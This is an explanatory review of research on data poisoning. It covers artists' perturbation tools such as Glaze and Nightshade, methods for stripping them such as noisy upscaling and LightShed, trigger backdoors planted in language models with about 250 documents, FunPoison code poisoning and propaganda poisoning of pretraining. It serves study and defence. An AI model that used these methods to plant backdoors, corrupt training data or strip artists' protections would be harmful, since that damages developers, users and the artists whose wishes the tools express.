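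The most alarming result was damage to the whole model. When the researchers attacked 250 concepts with 100 images each, SDXL did worse than a model from 2017 on standard measures of image quality and fit to the prompt. With 500 concepts, it scored close to a system that outputs random noise, even for prompts that nobody had targeted. The 250-concept attack used 25,000 poisoned images, which is a fifth of the batch if there were 100,000 clean ones, or a third if there were 50,000, the figure in the paper's appendix. The model trained from scratch needed attacks on 500 concepts for similar damage, or 50,000 poisoned images beside a million clean ones, a poison rate of nearly 5%. Degrading the whole model thus required a far larger share of the data than corrupting one word did, as theory would suggest.

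### Where a perturbation takes effect

Later studies examined why such small changes work and where they fail. According to *CAT* (2025), a study of how well protective perturbations hold up, they work mainly by distorting the image's compressed features. In *VOID* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues examined 24 protection methods and found that the distortion was usually modest. The features of a protected picture stayed much closer to the original than to the intended decoy. The feature extractor weakened the perturbation, and the noise added in training weakened it further. *VOID* proposes its own tool to replace the methods it criticises. Still, the two findings are compatible, because a slight distortion may be enough to confuse fine-tuning on a handful of pictures without hiding what they show.

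Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one new word for an object and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They mapped which parts of a training picture the new word affected at each level of added noise. With clean pictures, the word's effect was concentrated on the object, but with poisoned ones it spread across the whole image, including the background, mostly at low and middle noise levels. The poison has little to corrupt at very high levels, because the picture has almost vanished and the model can predict the noise without learning anything about the object.

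Researchers tested six perturbation methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, not including Glaze or Nightshade. Generated pictures scored 0.46 for resemblance to the real object after clean training, and an average of 0.21 after poisoned training. The average returned to 0.46 when the researchers compressed the training pictures, trained only at higher noise levels and ignored most of the background. Ignoring the background works well for an object with a clear outline, such as a toy elephant, but it would probably help an imitator of a painter's style much less, because style fills the whole canvas.

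Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, examined Glaze and Nightshade using four versions of nine pictures: clean, Glazed, Nightshaded, and treated with both. They studied how LightShed's detection network represented these pictures, so their results describe a detector, not an image generator. The network grouped the pictures by subject, with smaller differences between treatments inside each group. The perturbations were regular and followed the image's content, which helps explain why software can find them even though people hardly see them.

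Using both tools made the perturbation easier to detect, and the network responded to the images much as it did to those treated with Glaze alone, which was applied last. This is awkward for artists, because the tools' makers recommend combining them. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, the illustrator Mignon Zakuga describes running every piece through Nightshade and then Glaze, as Ben Zhao advised, although cloaking a single image can take hours. The detector study doesn't show whether the second treatment also weakens Nightshade's effect on a generator.

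### Whether the results hold for newer models

There appears to be no published test of Glaze or Nightshade on an image generator released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers mostly test even new protection methods on old models. Kang and colleagues (November 2026) ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and further checks on versions 1.5 and XL. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) covers transfer between the same three models, all released in 2023 or earlier. Qiu and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 when they checked whether their method carried over to other models.

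Protection can fail to transfer even between these older models. Styborski and colleagues made their poisons with Stable Diffusion 1.5. These lowered the similarity score from 0.41 to 0.16 on version 2.1, but only from 0.35 to 0.33 on SDXL, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Nightshade poison made on Stable Diffusion 2 did transfer well to SDXL, with a 78% success rate. But Nightshade uses a different perturbation, and its experiment updated a whole model instead of teaching it a single word, so neither result can be used to predict the other.

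Newer systems differ more because recent image editors have replaced the U-Net, the network that removes noise in older models, with transformers, the design behind most language models, according to *Copying As Defense* (2026). The paper identifies only one earlier protection method built for editors of this kind. Older methods may still have some effect on them, but good results on Stable Diffusion are weak evidence that they do.

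Experts disagree about how much a change in model design should matter for protection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, that models trained in the usual way have relied on details people can't see through a decade of new designs, so protection can be adapted to each generation. This is a good reason to expect new tools to work on new models, but less reason to expect old perturbations to protect pictures that developers have already collected. The survey also found that most protections had been tested only against opponents that were fixed or adapted weakly.

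Nightshade's experiments also assumed that the poisoned images were already in the training set, with the attacked word in their captions. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classes Nightshade as an attack on fine-tuning, the focus of most research on poisoning image generators. Much less is known about poisoning full-scale pretraining, which is expensive to repeat. Outsiders can test Glaze on any service that accepts pictures for fine-tuning, as its makers did with Scenario.gg. Testing Nightshade requires adding pictures to the developer's own training data, so only the companies behind closed commercial generators can run controlled experiments on them.

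## Experiments on removing image protection

Purification strips the perturbation out of a picture before training. Glaze and Nightshade make this easier because they have to keep the perturbation nearly invisible. Artists will post a protected picture only if it still looks like their work. An imitator wants only what people can see, such as the colours and the brushwork. Software that redraws the visible picture and generates new fine detail therefore removes much of the perturbation and keeps nearly everything the imitator needs.

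Image generators are good at this kind of redrawing because they have learned what ordinary pictures look like from millions of examples. But redrawing can also smooth away texture that matters to a painting, and broad, gradual perturbations are harder to remove than fine-grained ones.

### Noise and upscaling against Glaze

IMPRESS, the first purification method aimed at Glaze, appeared in 2023. The Glaze team objected that its creators had evaluated it with automatic scores instead of human judges, and that it worked poorly on artists who weren't already famous. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) designed their tests to meet both objections, using human raters and choosing five historical and five contemporary artists. Besides Glaze, they tested Mist, another tool for artists, and Anti-DreamBooth, which is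 meant to stop people from generating fake pictures of a particular person.

They assumed that an artist had protected every picture online, which is the best case for the artist. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures after trying to remove the protection, and generated images for ten prompts. They also made imitations from the unprotected originals. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then compared each pair of images and chose the better one, once for quality and once for style. The measure was

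success rate = votes for the imitation made from protected art ÷ all votes

A rate of 50% means raters couldn't tell that the imitator had started from protected pictures, and a rate near zero means the protection worked.

The researchers compared four ways of removing the protection. The first added random noise to the pictures. The second, DiffPure, added noise and then used an image generator to redraw the picture. The third, noisy upscaling, added noise and then cleaned it up with a model built for enlarging pictures. The fourth was an improved and more complex version of IMPRESS.

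Noisy upscaling did best, with a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answers the Glaze team's second objection. The Glaze team had tested a similar method, which compresses pictures instead of adding noise before enlarging them, and found that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues explain that the enlarging model magnifies the flaws left by compression but removes random noise well because it was trained on noisy pictures.

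Glaze also did worse than its makers had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. Raters preferred the imitation made from Glazed art 30% of the time, while the original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between the Glaze team's fine-tuning script and a standard public one, and artists can't control which script an imitator uses.

An imitator can also try all four methods and keep the best picture. That strategy matched or beat imitation from unprotected art for most artists, but the comparison was biased in its favor because it used four attempts at each image and the baseline used one.

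Protection varied a great deal between artists. Some kept much more than the median, and these were often artists whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. Martin and colleagues note that heavily textured pictures hide a perturbation better than flat areas of colour, where it is easier to separate from the picture.

The study covered only ten artists, too few to estimate how many painters fall into each group. The raters weren't artists, whereas the Glaze team had surveyed more than a thousand people from the artist community. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. They argue that lay judgement counts because lay people buy art. That is reasonable for book covers and games, but less so for art sold to collectors.

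The study used Glaze 1.1.1. Version 2.0 came out after the rating had finished, and the same methods worked on it. The researchers told the Glaze team about their results before publishing, and the team released version 2.1 to resist these attacks. According to *GLEAN* (2024), which describes another removal method, the Glaze team argued publicly that noisy upscaling and DiffPure discard information and so lower image quality. Hönig and colleagues reported no visible flaws from noisy upscaling.

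The update had limited value for two reasons. It did nothing for pictures that artists had already posted, because an imitator who holds a copy can choose a removal method later. By September 2024, *GLEAN* had also trained its method on pictures protected with version 2.1. It called the results promising, a weaker claim than Hönig and colleagues made about the earlier versions.

### LightShed: detect, reconstruct, subtract

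Noisy upscaling treats every picture the same way, whether or not it contains a perturbation. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) took a more targeted approach. Glaze and Nightshade are free to download, so the researchers could run them on their own pictures and study the difference between each original and its protected copy.

They used these pairs to train an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a compact code and builds an output from it. Most autoencoders rebuild the whole picture. LightShed's ignores the subject matter and rebuilds only the perturbation. For a picture x, it produces an estimate δ̂ of what the protective tool added. The rest takes two steps:

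1. Compute the entropy of δ̂, a measure of how varied its values are. An unprotected picture should give a nearly blank estimate with low entropy. If the entropy is above a threshold, flag the picture as protected.
2. Subtract the estimate, so that the cleaned picture is x − δ̂.

This works because the perturbations are regular. If a tool added a completely unpredictable pattern to each picture, the network would have nothing to learn.

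LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and no clean ones in the researchers' tests. At that rate, two poisoned images in 10,000 would get past it. A rough extrapolation from Nightshade's experiments suggests that about 12,500 poisoned images would have to enter a training set of 600 million to corrupt the word "dragon". If LightShed screened the images first, protesters would have to get more than 60 million into the crawl, about a hundred times the number of dragon-related images in the whole set. The detection rate would probably be lower for images that websites have shrunk or compressed, but even if the detector missed 5%, protesters would need 250,000 poisoned images instead of 12,500.

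LightShed's effectiveness against other tools is less certain. Foerster and colleagues report that a single LightShed model can recognise pictures protected in several ways and that the method also works on Glaze. However, recognising a perturbation is easier than removing it cleanly. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, tested the version of LightShed that its developers had trained on Mist. They used it to clean Mist-protected photographs of cats, trained an image model on the results and asked people to compare that model's images with those from a model trained on unprotected photographs. People preferred the images from the unprotected photographs in more than 85% of pairs, so LightShed cleaned poorly even against a tool it had been trained on.

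Protective tools that LightShed was not trained on are harder for it to handle. Martin and colleagues suggest that future tools might use less regular perturbations, spread unevenly across the image. Such a tool could escape detection at first, but anyone who can download it can make new training pairs. A developer therefore has to do some work for each new tool but not for each new image, unless the tool's makers vary the perturbation so much that no number of examples reveals a pattern.

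LightShed's developers presented it as a warning to artists. One of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, called it "a chance to co-evolve defenses" in a University of Cambridge statement. According to the LightShed website, the team shares the code only with researchers who request it. This may slow casual imitators but would hardly stop a company with its own machine-learning staff, since the paper describes the method.

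### Dropping a picture or cleaning it

LightShed can detect protected images and remove their protection. Detection lets a developer leave an artist's work out of training, as many artists have asked, while removal lets the developer train on it against the artist's wishes.

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues anticipate detection and point out that any detector would have to handle millions or billions of pictures. Even if one could, they argue, Nightshade would act as a "do-not-train" filter, because developers would discard any picture treated with it. They imagine Disney treating its pictures of Cinderella and agreeing with other companies on which wrong images to link to "mermaid". If developers discarded all these pictures, Disney would have enforced an opt-out that it could not enforce through robots.txt.

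This argument holds only if developers stop at detection. The table compares what happens to two kinds of user.

| Developer's response | Artist who wants to stay out of training | Protester who wants to damage the model |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | The work goes in but misleads the model | Succeeds if enough pictures get in |
| Detects and drops the picture | Succeeds | Fails |
| Purifies the picture and trains on it | Fails | Fails |

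How a developer responds to a protected picture probably depends on how easily it can replace the picture. A general image model can do without one illustrator's work, so the developer loses almost nothing by dropping it. Discarding some clean pictures by mistake would also do little harm. A detector that wrongly discarded one clean picture in a thousand would remove only 600,000 from a set of 600 million.

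Someone who wants to copy a particular painter needs that painter's pictures, so they have to remove any protection from them, a process called purification. This makes purification a greater threat than detection to Glaze, which artists use mainly against imitators. Nightshade is meant to damage models, and developers can prevent that by detecting the altered pictures and leaving them out of training, so detection is the greater threat to it. Developers can still keep the files and purify them later.

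### When ordinary image models do the cleaning

Pleimling and colleagues asked whether an imitator needs a specialised method such as LightShed. They gave five existing image-editing models protected pictures and a short, plain-language instruction to remove the noise. Four were open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much larger FLUX, and the fifth was the image model in OpenAI's GPT-4o. None had any information about the protective tools.

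The researchers ran eight case studies on six protection schemes. Three of the schemes were watermarks, hidden marks that identify a picture's origin. A fourth, SIREN, leaves a trace in any model that trains on a picture, so that the owner can show the picture was used. UnGANable is meant to stop people manipulating photographs of faces, and Mist protects artists against imitation. The study did not include Glaze or Nightshade.

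One test of Mist used 19 paintings by Van Gogh. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them and used a classifier to identify the style of the images it generated. Without cleaning, Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions for only 1.3% of the images. INSIGHT, a specialised removal method that uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide to how it looks to people, raised the share to 48.2%. Cleaning with FLUX raised it to 74.6%. Van Gogh was still the classifier's top prediction for only 4.1% of images, so either the imitations were imperfect or the classifier was unreliable.

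In a second test, people compared images from models trained on cleaned photographs of cats. When judging how well an image showed a cat, they preferred the results from photographs cleaned by GPT-4o to those from photographs cleaned by LightShed or noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of pairs. More than 80% of the time, they preferred them to images from a model trained on unprotected photographs. The study was small, with 15 participants in one part and six in the other. Participants' judgments of quality also showed no statistically significant difference between images from models trained on unprotected photographs and images from models trained on uncleaned, Mist-protected ones. GPT-4o's lead may therefore come partly from making more attractive pictures rather than from removing the protection.

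Larger and newer models removed protection better. The test of UnGANable measured how often a manipulated face still matched the real person, which the protection had reduced to zero. Cleaning with Stable Diffusion 1.5 restored the match for 63% of faces, as did simple blurring, and Stable Diffusion 3 restored it for 78%. The protection on a picture posted today therefore has to withstand image models that are likely to get better at removing it every year.

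Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protection by building their cleaning model into the process that creates the perturbation, so that the protective tool could search for changes that survive cleaning. With UnGANable, the protection survived on only 17% of pictures in a small test. With SIREN, the cleaned pictures left no usable trace.

One more promising direction is a watermark called VINE, which uses broad, gradual changes instead of fine grain. FLUX left 88% of these marks detectable. However, the marks were concentrated at the edges of the picture, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture cut the detectable share to about 7%. A protective tool could try to use broad changes without relying on the edges, but artists might then notice the changes.

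A purpose-built attack can recover still more. In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) first measured the damage that protection does. They passed protected pictures through a generator's feature extractor and turned the features back into pictures. The results were much less faithful than with unprotected pictures, which means the features no longer described the pictures properly. Fine-tuning on these features also produced errors up to about 25% higher.

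Their method repairs the features instead of the picture. The first stage adjusts the features until they turn back into the posted picture accurately and are easy for the generator to learn from. This removes most of the fine-grained disturbance but also some quality. The second stage restores detail by keeping every pixel close to its value in the posted picture.

The researchers tested the method on pictures of faces, cats and sheep protected by Anti-DreamBooth and four similar tools. They did not test it against Glaze or Nightshade. The table shows the results for faces protected with Anti-DreamBooth, after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1. FID measures the distance between generated and original images, so a lower score is better for the imitator. The last column comes from a separate study in which 100 people picked the images with the best quality and closest resemblance to the original.

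| Treatment before fine-tuning | FID | How often people picked the images |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected originals | 172 | not included |
| Protected, no removal | 364 | 8.8% |
| IMPRESS | 313 | 18.1% |
| DiffPure | 203 | 43.8% |
| GrIDPure (DiffPure applied in small tiles) | 202 | 40.6% |
| Random noise | 187 | 49.4% |
| Two-stage method | 168 | 71.9% |

The two-stage method closed the whole gap on these faces and most of it on cats and sheep. Random noise, the crudest treatment, outperformed three methods designed for purification. It also did so in the user study, although GrIDPure did better on images protected with another tool, SimAC.

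Xu and colleagues also ran their method on unprotected faces, and the imitations improved slightly. An imitator could therefore process every picture without knowing which ones are protected. But the method requires full access to an image model's inner workings, which open models provide.

Makers of protective tools have begun to test against removal from the start. *BlurGuard* (2025) measured how much protection remained after each of seven purification methods and used the worst result as the score. Its tool beat most competitors on this test while altering pictures about as visibly as Glaze does. The test is more demanding than those the early tools faced, but it covers only existing removal methods.

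### When protection helps the person editing the picture

Protection has another weakness when nobody tries to remove the perturbation. People can give a finished image model a single picture and ask for a changed version, without any fine-tuning. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, tested whether protection stops this. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the protection tools Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard, which is meant to prevent photo editing.

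Researchers took captions from a collection of more than 8,000 photographs and changed them slightly or completely. A caption about a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin might become one about a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, or one about two cats on a couch. An image-editing model then edited each photograph to match the new caption, once with PhotoGuard's protection and once without. Two automatic scores measured how well each edited image matched its new caption.

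In 54% to 68% of cases, the edit of the protected photograph matched the caption at least as well as the edit of the original. When the researchers asked for a style change, such as turning a photograph into a Cubist picture, the figure for PhotoGuard was 68% to 78%. For paintings protected with Glaze or Mist, it was only 54% to 57%.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to how the editing works. As the model removes noise, it tends to keep the cleaner regions of the picture and replace the noisier ones with new content that follows the user's prompt. A perturbation acts as extra noise, so the prompt has more influence over the result.

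The scores are an imperfect measure of failure because an edit that followed the words perfectly but lost most of the original picture would score well, and PhotoGuard is partly meant to break the link between the edit and the original. The larger gains for captions unrelated to the photograph fit this reading. The results for Glaze and Mist are close to an even split, so their protection made little difference to this kind of editing. Glaze's makers designed it mainly to disrupt fine-tuning, which the experiment doesn't test.

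### Whether removal works on billions of pictures

Nearly all these experiments processed between a few dozen and a few thousand pictures, which is enough to judge the threat from an individual imitator. Xu and colleagues' method takes about six minutes per picture on a consumer graphics card, so someone copying a painter from 20 pictures would need two hours, compared with days or weeks to learn the style by hand. Pleimling and colleagues spent about $73 on editing with GPT-4o. The argument that protective tools make imitation harder or more expensive is therefore weak against a determined imitator, though it may still hold for someone who gives up when the first attempt looks wrong.

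Running the two-stage method on a training set of 600 million pictures would take one such card about 6,800 years. Detecting the protected pictures first would make the job far smaller. If one picture in a thousand were protected and a detector found them all, a thousand cards could clean those 600,000 pictures in about 60 hours. Dropping them instead would take no further computing. The Nightshade team is right that a filter must cope with billions of pictures, but developers already run automatic filters over every picture they collect, and a detector such as LightShed would be one more.

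A developer may be able to defeat the protection without processing the pictures. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues found that training an image model to resist perturbations spoiled the imitations. A newer approach strengthens only the feature extractor, the part of the model that both tools target. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a generator on 10,000 images containing various shares of Nightshade poison and reported that the stronger extractor neutralised the poison. It also neutralised Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard when the model edited protected pictures.

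The stronger extractor adds no cleaning step for each picture, so the extra computation it needs hardly grows with the size of the training set. If the result holds for full-scale pretraining, which the researchers didn't test, the argument from scale would be much weaker. The accidental opt-out that detection provides would also disappear, because the developer would have no reason to find out which pictures are protected.

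There appears to be no public evidence that the developer of a major image model runs LightShed, purifies protected art or uses a strengthened extractor to get around protection. Developers may do so quietly, or too few protected pictures may reach their models to make it necessary. The researchers behind the two 2026 attacks have published their code, so developers have access to the methods. A large company also has reason to drop protected pictures rather than clean them, since removing an artist's protection could carry legal risk and would be hard to describe as an oversight.

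## Experiments on poisoning text and code models

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check, so it matters how many bad documents it takes to change one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for one kind of fault in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, training 72 language models from scratch. About 250 documents were enough, regardless of the model's size. Protesters and journalists have since applied that number to a different kind of damage.

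### What 250 documents did

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran the study with two British institutes. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce random nonsense after a particular phrase, the trigger. To test whether the amount of clean text mattered independently of model size, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They ran every combination three times.

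They then had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. The table's last column gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
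|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger, including the largest, where only about one training token in 620,000 was poisoned. The smallest model was affected least even though poison made up the largest share of its training data, so that share did not decide the outcome. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

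In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Fine-tuning the chat models Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. According to the formula they fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo, multiplying the training data by 100 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. They caution that many other formulas would fit the same data.

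Clean text probably doesn't dilute the poison because it almost never contains the trigger. The trigger is an extreme case of the rare mark in the collective-action formula.

Without the trigger, the models wrote ordinary text. On eight standard tests of language and reasoning, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original.

### How long the backdoor lasted

Souly and colleagues also continued training the backdoored Pythia on clean text alone. The trigger worked less often over time, but the decline was slow and its speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one test, the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder for a developer to find by accident.

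Fine-tuning removed the backdoor faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia to answer German questions in English, and the trigger almost stopped working. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples taught the models nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, so a developer who didn't know about a backdoor would remove it this way only if ordinary training happened to cover the same behaviour.

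The researchers did not test the full sequence of training that turns a commercial model into a chatbot, and the earlier results they cite are mixed. In one study of models with up to 7 billion parameters, backdoors that trigger gibberish survived later training, but backdoors meant to make a model obey harmful requests mostly did not. In another study, backdoors in Claude models survived safety training, especially in larger models, but they had been planted by fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

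### Why 250 documents would not ruin a chatbot

TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* opened by saying that 250 corrupted files can make advanced models "collapse instantly", though it later described the trigger. It also listed Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that 250 documents had corrupted, but the researchers had only fine-tuned those two, in separate experiments. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, explained the backdoor correctly but concluded that a few bad inputs can "spoil the entire output".

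SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes the protest project as inspired by research on how little malicious data an attack needs. But the poison Futurism describes is code with logic errors and other bugs, and it has no trigger. It is meant to degrade models generally, and the count of 250 doesn't apply to that kind of attack.

A model trained on ordinary-looking programs with bugs also learns from all the correct programs that do similar things, so the damage depends on the poison's share of the data. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do because they were studying overall quality. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) builds the same assumption about share into its simplest measure of data quality, one minus the corrupted share. By that measure, 250 poisoned documents leave the 13-billion-parameter model's training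 data 99.99984% clean.

If 1% poison raised perplexity by 10% and the damage were proportional to the poison rate, those documents would raise perplexity on ordinary text by about 0.0016%, too little to detect. Supplying 1% of that model's training data would take about 1.5 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Supplying 1% of a ten-trillion-token training set would take about 60 million.

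A backdoor could still suit some protesters. Anthropic points out that someone might place a trigger on certain websites to make a model unusable when it retrieves their pages. That would keep a chatbot away from those sites without making it less reliable elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a partner in the study, warns that backdoors can also make models take forbidden actions, such as leaking sensitive data. This risk matters most for agents that act on a user's behalf.

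Planting a backdoor may still reduce a model's ordinary ability. In *Poison with Style* (2026), a code model solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, before poisoning and about 80% afterwards. Its score on a second test fell from 90.5% to about 84%. These losses are much smaller than those researchers have caused when they set out to make a code model worse.

### FunPoison and the owner of a code collection

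*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FunPoison, a tool for people who publish code and don't want others to fine-tune models on it. CoProtector, an earlier tool with the same aim, mostly worked by breaking the code, which also made it useless to legitimate users. It had a noticeable effect only when the owner poisoned the whole collection.

FunPoison poisons code by adding short fragments that compile and run without changing the program's result. It takes the fragments from real code, repairs them so that each compiles by itself, and rejects any that could affect files, networks or other parts of the program. It places the rest among lines that run and gives each new variable a trivial use, because code-cleaning tools tend to delete unused variables.

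To check that poisoning didn't break the code, the researchers poisoned 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The library still passed all 57,764 of its tests.

They then fine-tuned several models on 100,000 Java functions, poisoning 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of them. At the 100% setting, only about 80% of functions had a safe place for a fragment. The table shows the share of programming problems each model solved on the first attempt.

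| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | HumanEval-X | 31% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | MBPP | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | HumanEval-X | 29% | 31% | 23% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct, 7 billion | HumanEval-X | 30% | 38% | 30% |

The poison harmed the smallest model in the table most. Fine-tuning only failed to improve CodeLlama-Instruct, which is enough for an owner who wants to make unauthorised fine-tuning pointless. The differences for the 7-billion-parameter models are also less certain, because the Java test has only 164 problems, so six percentage points is about ten problems. When the researchers allowed more randomness in the answers, the poisoned CodeLlama and the original both solved 23% of the problems.

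The models had learned to write the useless fragments themselves. After training with 10% poison, 415 of the 435 trivial variable uses in DeepSeek-Coder's answers were in programs that failed. This alone proves little, because most of that model's programs failed anyway. In a more convincing test, Xiao and colleagues put the same fragments in branches of the code that could never run, and the model then performed as well as it did after clean fine-tuning. Since models train on code without running it, the harm must depend on where the fragments appear among the surrounding lines.

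Software for finding poison didn't help much. Two methods designed for code only reduced the poison rate from 10% to about 8%, and the fine-tuned model remained worse than the original. A more aggressive method reduced it to 5.1% but discarded 42% of the clean functions. Automatic code checks raised the same alerts for poisoned and clean programs. The researchers also asked two language models to rewrite 500 poisoned functions, and GPT-4, the more capable of the two, succeeded on only 6%. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and coding models have improved so much since that this is weak evidence about what a developer could do today.

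### Why a fine-tuning set is easier to poison than the web

In FunPoison's experiments, the fine-tuning set consists of the owner's code, so the owner can choose the poison rate, which few protesters can do. Poisoning 10% of 100,000 functions means altering 10,000 of them. If a developer collected those 10,000 functions in a training set of 100 million, the poison rate would be 0.01%, a hundredth of the lowest rate in the experiments. The model would also learn Java mostly from other people's clean code.

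A company can easily test a model before and after fine-tuning it. If the model's score had fallen from 31% to 20%, the company would notice and could go back to the original, so the public would probably never use the worse version. FunPoison can therefore succeed as a deterrent without making any widely used model less reliable. A developer who pretrains a large model can't check so easily, because there may be no version trained on clean data to compare it with.

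The owner can also give licensed customers a clean copy, which isn't possible when everyone sees the same page on the open web. Xiao and colleagues recommend that owners disclose the poisoning and not use it by default in collaborative open-source projects. Poison Fountain's operators instead hope that AI developers will take in the poison unknowingly.

The two kinds of poison also need different defences. A developer who runs collected programs against tests could discard some of Poison Fountain's code, because its logic is often broken. Programs poisoned by FunPoison would pass, because they still work correctly.

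### Wrong facts and wrong code at low rates

A false claim about a single subject falls between a backdoor and general degradation. It has no secret trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about that subject, but it competes only with other text on the same subject. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this with slanted statements about three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and made the statements 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring one company than to the same statements with the names swapped.

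The poison clearly shifted the models towards the favoured company, and the shift was about the same at every model size, especially at the higher poisoning rates. At the lowest rate, the largest model was trained on roughly 520,000 poisoned tokens, about as much text as four novels.

Because the poisoned share was fixed, the larger models, which trained on more text, also trained on more poison. The largest trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest but was no more biased. If the outcome depended only on the number of poisoned documents, as it did for the backdoors, the bias should probably have grown. The share may therefore matter more for subjects that ordinary text also discusses, but the researchers didn't test a fixed number of documents. The bias may also have already reached its maximum in the smallest model.

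These statements were consistent with each other, which seems to help poison in general. Language models trained on contradictory answers to the same question tend to favour the correct one, according to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). Its main experiments included each problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers followed one coherent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Models did favour the truth over a differently constructed false rule, so it remains unclear which kinds of falsehood they can resist.

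If protesters each invent their own errors, those errors may therefore partly cancel out, while the correct version stays the same everywhere. Coordinated errors should do more harm. Poison Fountain's central feed could coordinate them, but if the bugs vary from one generated document to the next, they may act like scattered noise in training.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on Poison Fountain's output, or mixed a low share of subtly wrong code into pretraining and measured how well the model programs afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples, most of which would pass a public filter for code, but they did not test the data's effect on a model. FunPoison comes closest, but it used correct code, fine-tuning and poisoning rates of 1% or more.

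### Whether later training corrects the errors

The further training that developers give a chatbot after pretraining seems to weaken planted opinions considerably. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. If the trend continues, commercial models, which are far larger, would keep even less. That isn't certain, because the researchers compared probabilities for short statements, and a faint bias might still appear in a longer answer.

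Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison from gibberish documents but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting preserves the meaning of a page, so a fluent false claim is more likely to survive it than gibberish is.

Training can also make a model more resistant before it is exposed to any poison. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes a short first stage of training on artificial data. In models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters, this stage reduced the harm from later training on deliberately corrupted text. The corruption included shuffled tokens and damaged passages, which resemble a tarpit's output more than a plausible bug or a false date.

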